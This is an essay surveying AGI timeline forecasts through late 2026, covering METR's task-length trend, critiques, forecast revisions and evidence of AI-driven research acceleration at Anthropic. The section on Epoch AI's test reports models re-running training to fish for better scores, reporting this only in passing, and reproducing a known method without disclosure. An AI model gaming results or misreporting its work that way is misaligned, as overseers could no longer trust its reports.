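| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 | A demanding Turing test |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 | Every task, better than people |
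| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | The same four conditions as Metaculus |

The leaders' date is the least well supported entry in the table. Their best-known statements contained no 25 percent estimate, so Todd must have inferred one. The table also compares forecasts from three different years, and researchers or superforecasters asked again in 2025 might well have given earlier dates. Todd concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility, and that expert opinion could neither establish it nor rule it out. He could have reached this conclusion without the leaders, since the other four dates range from 2027 to 2047.

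### METR's measurements

All these forecasts were opinions, but Todd and others relied on measurements of task length that METR published in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then had 13 AI models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempt the same ones.

The roughly 170 tasks were mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files was a shell script, took people a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial testing tool with specialized chip code took eight hours. A computer program could score every task.

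The longest tasks included seven machine-learning problems from RE-Bench, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. In November 2024, METR had found that experts gained more than AI from extra time on these problems. In the new study, a model passed one only if it matched the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours, so partial progress usually counted as failure.

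Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, and made their own estimates for 21 tasks. For each model, they then fitted a curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 percent, so *h* is the model's time horizon.

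Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, and those two points determine the rest of its curve.

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds, from the curve |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 19% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

METR (2026) later clarified that the horizon measures how much human work an AI can replace half the time, not how long the AI can work alone. AI usually does that work much faster than people do.

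Plotted against release dates, the horizons had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, or every seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to tasks that take a month, or 167 working hours. They started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and used a slightly different doubling time of 218 days:

167 hours ÷ 39 minutes ≈ 257, or about 8 doublings

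8 × 218 days ≈ 4.8 years

The full version of o1 came out in December 2024, so AI would reach month-long tasks in autumn 2029. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Date for month-long tasks |
|---|---|
| None | Autumn 2029 |
| o1's true horizon is half as long | Spring 2030 |
| o1's true horizon is a tenth as long | Autumn 2031 |
| Each doubling takes twice as long | Mid-2034 |
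| Doublings take 104 days, as they did among models from 2024 | Early 2027 |

METR pointed out in its summary of the study (2025) that even a tenfold error in measuring the horizon moves the forecast date by only about two years. An error in the doubling rate matters much more, and Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in the faster rate since 2024, which comes from only six models.

### Objections to the trend

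Many readers objected that success half the time is not good enough for real work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was about a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) converts this difference into a delay of two doublings, or about 14 months. When Ben West (2025), one of the study's authors, posted the result on an online forum, the commenter David Mathers replied that the delay mattered less than the risk that the trend would break down before AI could do a whole job. The shorter the tasks AI can do reliably today, the further the trend must continue, and the greater that risk.

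Another objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. To test this, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features of messy work, such as unclear goals, limited resources or the need to coordinate with others, and counted how many each task had. The average was 3.2 and no task had more than 8, while they thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. On tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which suggests that messiness delays AI progress on real work but doesn't prevent it, though none of the tasks compared was as messy as a research project.

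The human times also depend on who does the task. When METR gave five real problems from its own code to outside contractors, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio is typical, a problem that takes an outsider an hour takes an experienced employee about 3 to 12 minutes, and a one-hour horizon is much less useful to an employer than it sounds. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critic added that the tasks were contrived and that METR had timed a very small and biased sample of people.

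Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Epoch AI pointed out that AI can quickly find facts in texts that would take most people days to read, but fails at some spatial puzzles that people find simple. A horizon for software therefore does not show how close AI is to doing other work, though it is a better guide to AI research, much of which is coding.

These objections weaken the claim that AI in 2025 could do an hour of an employee's work. They matter less for the claim that AI was improving quickly and steadily at well-defined software tasks. To predict a date for AGI from that improvement, a forecaster still had to assume that the trend would continue and that long software tasks resemble a job.

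### Two arguments for longer timelines

Two essays from April 2025 challenged those assumptions. In one, Erdil forecast that fully automating remote work would take about 20 years. If the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling every 218 days, it would double more than 33 times in 20 years, growing from o1's 39 minutes to nearly four million working years, far longer than any task anyone needs an AI to do. Erdil could therefore be right only if the trend slows sharply or if success on METR's tasks is a poor guide to doing a job.

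Kwa and colleagues thought limits on computing would slow the trend somewhat, and Todd gave about even odds that progress would slow sharply around 2030. If horizons doubled only every two and a half years, AI would reach month-long tasks around 2045. Jobs also involve working with other people and recovering from serious mistakes, which METR's tasks mostly leave out.

METR's work suggests two replies. First, the gains on messier tasks show no sign yet of a plateau, although two years of data would be unlikely to reveal one. Second, Kwa and colleagues thought that AI would do a substantial part of AI research once its time horizon reached tens of hours, which would speed up the trend. This assumes much of what is in dispute, because Erdil's colleagues at Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing power to limit any such acceleration.

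In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that even very capable AI would change society slowly. In a 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues cite its example of electricity, which raised productivity across American factories only two to four decades after the first ones adopted it. Companies have to reorganize before a new technology makes them more productive, and regulation, legal liability and public opposition can delay them further.

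Early evidence fits this view. Research on Danish workers found that AI had very small economic effects through early 2024. In July 2025, METR reported a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. This misjudgment is also a reason to distrust AI company employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work.

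Sarma and colleagues also give counterarguments. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. More capable AI might help organizations adopt it. Electricity also had no measurable effect on productivity for decades, so we cannot tell from the lack of an effect today whether a large one is coming.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns how AI spreads, not when it becomes capable, so it is compatible with AGI by 2030. It also does little to rule out an intelligence explosion, because an AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for a hospital or a bank to reorganize. Capabilities could therefore advance rapidly inside a few laboratories while the wider economy changed slowly. Erdil's argument more directly challenges researchers who were preparing for an explosion soon.

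### Which forecasts moved before o1

The dates of the forecasts help to show what might have caused them to change.

| Forecaster | Earlier median | Later median | Did the change come before o1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | About 2070 (2020) | 2039 (October 2022) | Yes |
| Cotra | 2052 (2020) | 2040 (2022) | Yes |
| AI researchers | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (autumn 2023) | Yes |
| Metaculus users | 2039 (October 2022) | Mid-2030 (February 2025) | Unclear |
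| Lifland | Mid-2030s (spring 2024) | About 2031 (spring 2025) | Unclear |

Between 2020 and February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier by about 40 years. About 31 years of that shift came before October 2022, before ChatGPT's release and the executives' predictions from 2023 onward. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, so forecasters were probably responding to the companies' models well before the companies' predictions became prominent.

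The cause of the researchers' shift in 2023 is harder to identify. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and OpenAI's leaders and Amodei made their 2023 predictions. Respondents could have reacted to any of these, and Grace and colleagues did not ask which.

Two Metaculus readings more than two years apart cannot show how much of the last nine-year shift came after o1. Even daily readings might not separate the effect of new models from the effect of company leaders' statements, because OpenAI announced o3 only sixteen days before Altman said the company knew how to build AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets have often moved quickly after major model releases. This suggests that the models caused the movement, but companies tend to release a model and talk about the future in the same week.

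METR's study came after o1 and o3, but its seven-month doubling trend depended little on them. Kwa and colleagues found a similar rate whichever models they included. The faster rate since 2024, which Lifland and Jurkovic partly relied on, depended more on the reasoning models.

### How the companies influenced outside evidence

Outside evaluators depend on companies for the models they test. OpenAI had withdrawn public access to the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 before Kwa and colleagues did their study, so they tested newer models that OpenAI described as equivalent, but used the originals' release dates. They also checked their trend against developers' reported scores on SWE-bench Verified. One co-author had since joined Anthropic. None of this shows that the trend is wrong. METR ran the main tests itself and published its analysis code, which OpenAI had not done for o3's announced scores.

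Sarma and colleagues discuss such problems in their review, including OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. They also describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public chatbot leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organizations that forecast AI progress be independent of the companies whose progress they forecast.

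Investment in AI is also limited as independent evidence for the companies' predictions. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which looks like a serious bet that the technology will be transformative. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing the most often make the boldest predictions too. The predictions help justify the spending, which in turn makes them look credible. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind a rival, whatever it believes about the date of AGI.

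Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore observed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers later used the trend as a schedule, because any company that fell behind it would lose to its competitors. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A widely believed forecast of AGI could likewise help make itself accurate by attracting money and engineers, or it could delay AGI by leading governments to restrict AI.

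Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make them wrong in the same way, but they do not apply their warnings consistently. They write that the shift toward earlier dates is stronger evidence because it appears across "independent" methods. They also rate capital investment highly for consistency and independence after describing its circular relationship with company forecasts. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which human researchers then checked and revised. The researchers saw no systematic bias in the models' errors, but acknowledged that different models might share blind spots.

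### Counting the same evidence twice

An illustration with invented numbers shows why the overlap matters. Suppose five outside forecasters would each expect AGI in 2045 if they ignored the companies, and a company predicts 2029. Each forecaster gives the company's date a quarter of the weight and therefore publishes 2041:

0.75 × 2045 + 0.25 × 2029 = 2041

A reader who averages all six published dates gets 2039. The company's date has 37.5 percent of the weight in that average, compared with about 17 percent if the six dates were independent, because it counts once in full and makes up a quarter of each of the other five. If the other five forecasters had left the company's date out of their own forecasts, the average of all six would have been 2042.

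The mistake in this example is the reader's. The forecasters reasonably gave the company's prediction some weight, because it is evidence. Each forecast would add information only to the extent that the forecaster tested the company's claim against separate evidence, so one that merely repeated 2029 would add none, however good the forecaster's record. To combine the forecasts properly, the reader would need to know what each forecaster would have said without the company's prediction, and forecasters rarely publish that.

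Outside evidence has the same problem, and here the links are easier to trace. METR's data on task length appear in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", in Todd's case for AGI by 2030 and in the forecast behind *AI 2027*. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* calls them the main input to that forecast, which reached millions of people, including the US vice president. Kokotajlo called METR's result "probably the most important single piece of evidence about AGI timelines right now". Within a day or so, he and Lifland used it to calculate that AGI would arrive in 2028. METR's graph also became popular on social media and reached the Financial Times. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained that an intriguing graph does not necessarily mean very much.

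The people involved also overlapped. Jurkovic co-wrote both METR's study and the *AI 2027* forecast. Lifland, his co-author on the forecast, had helped lead Samotsvety and gave METR substantial comments on a draft of its study. Cotra commented on the draft too. These connections probably improved the work, because the reviewers knew the subject well, but they also made it more likely that the same assumptions would go unchallenged in several places. Todd, MacAskill and Moorhouse, and Lifland and Jurkovic each added their own reasoning about what would follow from the trend, but their three works relied on METR's data from the same 13 models, so they were not separate measurements of AI progress.

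## Mid-2025 to December 2026: how the predictions fared and whether the research continued

In the second half of 2025 many forecasters moved their AGI predictions later, typically by a year or more, but research on the intelligence explosion continued. This suggests that predictions of AGI within a few years were not the main reason researchers had turned to the subject. In 2026 several forecasters reversed direction and moved their predictions earlier. By November their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic.

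### Why forecasts lengthened in late 2025

Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by late January 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse had found a median of mid-2030 in February 2025, and from that starting point the shift is more than three years.

Disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, contributed to the change of mood. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers whom GPT-5 had nudged toward their view that they might have misunderstood it. Their argument about slow adoption did not depend on models ceasing to improve. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, noticed that some journalists and academics treated GPT-5 as proof that progress had more or less stopped, and he thought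 they were clearly wrong.

His own explanation was that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had not improved models at messier work as much as people in the industry had hoped. Reasoning models became much better at mathematics and coding, but they still could not book a flight or organize an event. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this result had lengthened his own timeline because it ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

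Wiblin reported that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. Developers could easily increase thinking time from almost nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to give every ordinary question ten or a hundred minutes. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer.

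Training looked expensive to scale up as well. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only one-millionth as efficiently as pretraining. A model may reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its answer was right, not which steps helped or hurt. Wiblin was not very confident that all this justified the longer forecasts, because AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before and had found something else to scale up each time.

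The *AI 2027* team moved its dates one to two years later, by Wiblin's account, after correcting its first model. The model had underestimated how much harder improvements become to find as AI advances, so that a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's predicted pace. At that rate, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75 percent.

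These changes were modest. A government that needs years to negotiate a treaty has much the same reason to start whether it expects AGI in 2031 or 2033, so the longer timelines were only a mild test of whether the research depended on predictions of early AGI.

### What happened to the research

Forethought raised its $5.2 million in the twelve months up to late 2025, when forecasts were lengthening. Some donors probably decided before forecasts changed, so the funding does not prove that they were indifferent to timelines, but it is hard to reconcile with a collapse of interest.

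In its first year, Forethought published more than 20 papers, including its report on AI-enabled coups and a series on how to make the future very good, not merely survivable. 80,000 Hours told Forethought that its research was one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems, which put extreme concentration of power second. Forethought also credits its work with prompting a former president of Y Combinator to start a venture capital fund for AI safety. It makes these claims on a page that asks for donations, though the ranking itself is public.

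The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, continued its work as its own timelines lengthened. It released a new forecasting model in December 2025, graded its old predictions in February 2026 and revised its dates in April. By August it had also published a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and a proposal for regulating the pace of AI development in the United States. The team had moved from forecasting an intelligence explosion toward recommending how governments should respond to one.

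METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, describes research on both what AI can do alone and the automation of AI development. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a list of more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Forecasters could use such ratings to follow automation task by task instead of guessing at it from benchmark scores.

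Even Narayanan and Kapoor, prominent skeptics of rapid change, announced in September 2025 that they would write less about AI's present effects and more about the medium term, and they renamed their newsletter accordingly.

Timelines lengthened for only about half a year, and an organization with money and staff under contract does not close that quickly, so continued output from existing groups is weak evidence about motives. New funding and new projects are better evidence, since donors and researchers could have held back. But the groups still visible are the ones that survived, and anyone who quietly dropped the subject in late 2025 would not have published a paper saying so.

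### The forecasts shorten again

When Wiblin recorded his explanation in January 2026, many people already thought it was out of date. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, and its coding agent, Claude Code, seemed to be overcoming the weakness at working independently that had disappointed people in 2025.

METR's measurements moved quickly too. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, listed time horizons of about 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for a version of GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by May 2026. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the measurements are METR's. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings, and it took at most 17 months:

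17 months ÷ 4.2 doublings ≈ 4 months per doubling

METR's original seven-month trend would have taken the horizon from 40 minutes to less than four hours in the same time. The faster rate that Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed, and that METR had trusted less, was more accurate. Wiblin's point about cost still applies, because some of the increase came from letting models reason for longer.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team defines an automated coder as AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount.

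By August the team wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, as they explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They subtract one from the speed-up and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, and programmers work three times as fast. The team also tried using revenue as a guide, and its forecast dates became slightly earlier.

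Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also reported that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which had grown about tenfold a year and was becoming a larger part of the total. This growth weakened the objection, made to Todd's 2025 essay, that the companies' revenue projections were too low for AGI to be near.

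### An expert panel two decades behind the companies

A much larger group of experts still gave forecasts far from the companies' dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, and superforecasters answered separately.

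The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labor it replaced. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

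Because the dates assume that AGI arrives this century, they make it sound nearer than the experts thought. Multiplying the median answers gives a rough correction:

- chance by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- chance by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%

Amodei had written that powerful AI would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Part of the gap comes from the wording of the question, since a panel may take years to agree that a system already in use counts as AGI. But wording can hardly explain a gap of two decades, and the panel had some knowledge of AI.

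The panel underestimated short-term progress. In late April the best model had an 80 percent time horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel may therefore have underestimated progress over the next ten years too, although progress on software tasks may not carry over to every office job.

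The superforecasters seem to have moved a long way since 2022, when a group of them gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by about 2047. With the same rough correction, their current forecast is 40 percent by that year. But the two figures are not fully comparable, because the earlier definition required robotic ability and the new one does not. On a different question, the Forecasting Research Institute followed the same people over nine months. The share of experts who thought AI in 2040 would most likely rank with electricity, as a technology of the century, rose from 38 to 53 percent. Over the same period, the Metaculus date for AGI moved later.

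### Can AI do AI research?

An intelligence explosion depends most on the premise that AI can take over AI research. Epoch AI, an outside group, tested this directly in 2026 by asking two models to invent a new method for training language models after pretraining (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). Researchers had recently published such a method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes, but neither model had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

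On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and at equal running time the valid part of the method achieved 15 percent. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. A company that used such a model for research would have to check everything the model reported.

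Epoch AI also tried two newer models that had apparently seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO without disclosing it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble making a known idea work as well as coming up with it.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. Agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

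Both tests were hard to pass. A published method that works well has been selected from many ideas that researchers tried, and a good human researcher with one attempt and 3,000 hours of chip time would often fail to match it. Three research problems are also a small sample. Still, the tests show that the models of mid-2026 could not be relied on to do AI research unsupervised, as a superhuman researcher would routinely have to.

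### How much AI speeds up the people

AI can make research much faster without being able to do it alone. In Davidson's model, AI that does half the tasks at least doubles research output. Evidence for such a speed-up comes mostly from inside AI companies.

Anthropic's early evidence was weak. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the company's models. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also cited its own earlier finding that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

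Anthropic also reported a roughly eightfold increase in the code it merged into its products and research systems in the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR reasoned that if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, then even instantaneous coding could at most double the code they produce. An eightfold increase means that other work does not limit output so strictly. But people may also now be writing code they would not have bothered with before, in which case research has sped up much less than eightfold. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions.

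In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up research but had not doubled its pace. A private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and said the company might plausibly have passed twofold. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of its main indicators.

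METR's staff had unusual access to Anthropic from August to October. They spent more than eleven weeks there, interviewed employees about fifteen times, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

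The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR thought that either Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did.

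METR's estimate of whether AI's help made better models arrive sooner is closer to the question than the tests of o1 and o3, which measured whether AI could do tasks that resemble research. However, readers cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models for the work.

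| Evidence from 2026 | Finding | Who produced it | Who supplied the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a training method | At most 15% of the human method's gain | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
| Open-ended research on two unpublished papers | Both results rejected | Outside researchers | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic's August report | Speed-up "not yet by a factor of 2" | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's merged code | About eight times as much | Anthropic | Anthropic |
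| METR's assessment | Progress about twice as fast, mostly because of AI | METR | Anthropic, with most key evidence redacted |

The outside tests gave less impressive results than Anthropic's own estimates, but the tests measured whether AI could work without people, while the estimates concern people working with AI. Anthropic also had unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Mythos.

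Mowshowitz also complained that so many people found METR's result surprising. AI company employees had been saying for months that what they saw at work made them expect rapid progress, and he asked why others had not treated this as evidence about the hidden data. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic was closer to the truth than the outsiders who discounted its claims, though at the low end of METR's range, Greenblatt would have been about right.

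In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Google DeepMind, by contrast, lists its thresholds for automated research as not reached in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 30 percent chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one by the end of 2027.

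### The November forecast

METR's assessment quickly changed the AI Futures Project's dates. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. It defined this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

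They calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this from METR's figures is to treat 80 percent of the doubling, on a multiplicative scale, as the work of AI:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The same formula shows how much depends on METR's very uncertain estimate.

| Overall pace compared with the past | Where the figure comes from | Part due to AI, if its share is 80% |
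|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Low end of METR's range | 1.2× |
| 1.4× | Index with all developers' models | 1.3× |
| 2× | METR's central estimate | 1.7× |
| 3× | High end of METR's range | 2.4× |

Under the team's August model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. A speed-up of 1.3 would have been much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

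| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that workers report in their own jobs | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI automates its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point of test-score improvement | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

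The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods use METR's study of Anthropic, Anthropic's own figures or workers' reports about themselves, and an error about that one company would move several dates together. The earliest date also becomes later when the team requires the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and they warned that the modeling might contain errors. The new forecast depended on an outsider's reading of data that Anthropic controlled. Metaculus users had no such access to a company when, before the end of 2022, they brought their date forward by three decades.

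In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR reported that it saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind this too.

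### How the executives' predictions turned out

The table lists twelve predictions that the three leaders and Anthropic made between September 2024 and March 2025. Six of them have deadlines that are still years away.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, November 2024 | "AGI", when asked what excited him about 2025 | End of 2025, if he meant it as a prediction | Missed |
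| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents might "join the workforce" and change how much companies produce | End of 2025 | Partly met |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed for code in general |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI perhaps writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed in general, nearly true of some Anthropic engineers |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None, since 2026 was the earliest date | Not arrived, but not refuted |
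| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open for a few more months |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI, probably during Trump's term | January 2029 | Open |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 | Open |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI in three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Open |
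| Amodei, February 2025 | Powerful AI "almost certainly no later than 2030" | End of 2030 | Open |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | AGI begins to appear in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence, possibly in "a few thousand days" | About 2030 to 2035 | Open |

Altman's prediction about agents is hard to grade because he said only that they might join the workforce. Programmers started giving them real work. But Wiblin saw a growing gap in 2025 between what models could do in demonstrations and how much they changed most workplaces, and there is no sign that agents materially changed the output of companies in general that year. Late in 2026 they still could not substitute for staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects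 of an employee.

Amodei's prediction about code was too early, though less so for Anthropic than for everyone else. In 2026 he wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Even where AI writes nearly all the code, research may speed up much less than that share suggests, as the dispute over Anthropic's merged code showed.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 has the next deadline. The company says such a system would, among other things, match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work alone for days or weeks. The models tested in 2026 by Epoch AI and in the two papers fell well short of this in AI research, but Anthropic has newer models. Missing the deadline by a year would embarrass the company but make little difference to anyone planning for an intelligence explosion.

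The leaders have also started to predict when an automated AI researcher will arrive, which would be easier to recognize than AGI. In late 2025 Altman said he expected to have one by 2028, and earlier that year Hassabis had said one was a few years away. These dates are close to the AI Futures Project's forecast and much earlier than the expert panel's forecast for AGI, though an automated researcher could come well before AI that does every office job.

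Amodei's public message changed more than his predicted dates did. In September 2026, by Brinsa's account, he named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. Fundraising alone does not easily explain this call. But a company can easily call for a slowdown while keeping its own pace, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported his appeal alongside METR's finding that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as the year before.

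In November, Anthropic repeated its claim in the document it filed to sell shares to the public. Cotra reported that the filing said the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors can sue over a false statement in such a filing, which makes the claim more credible than one made in an essay or an interview. But listing every risk it can think of also protects the company, and "may" commits it to very little.

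### Fast capabilities, slow institutions

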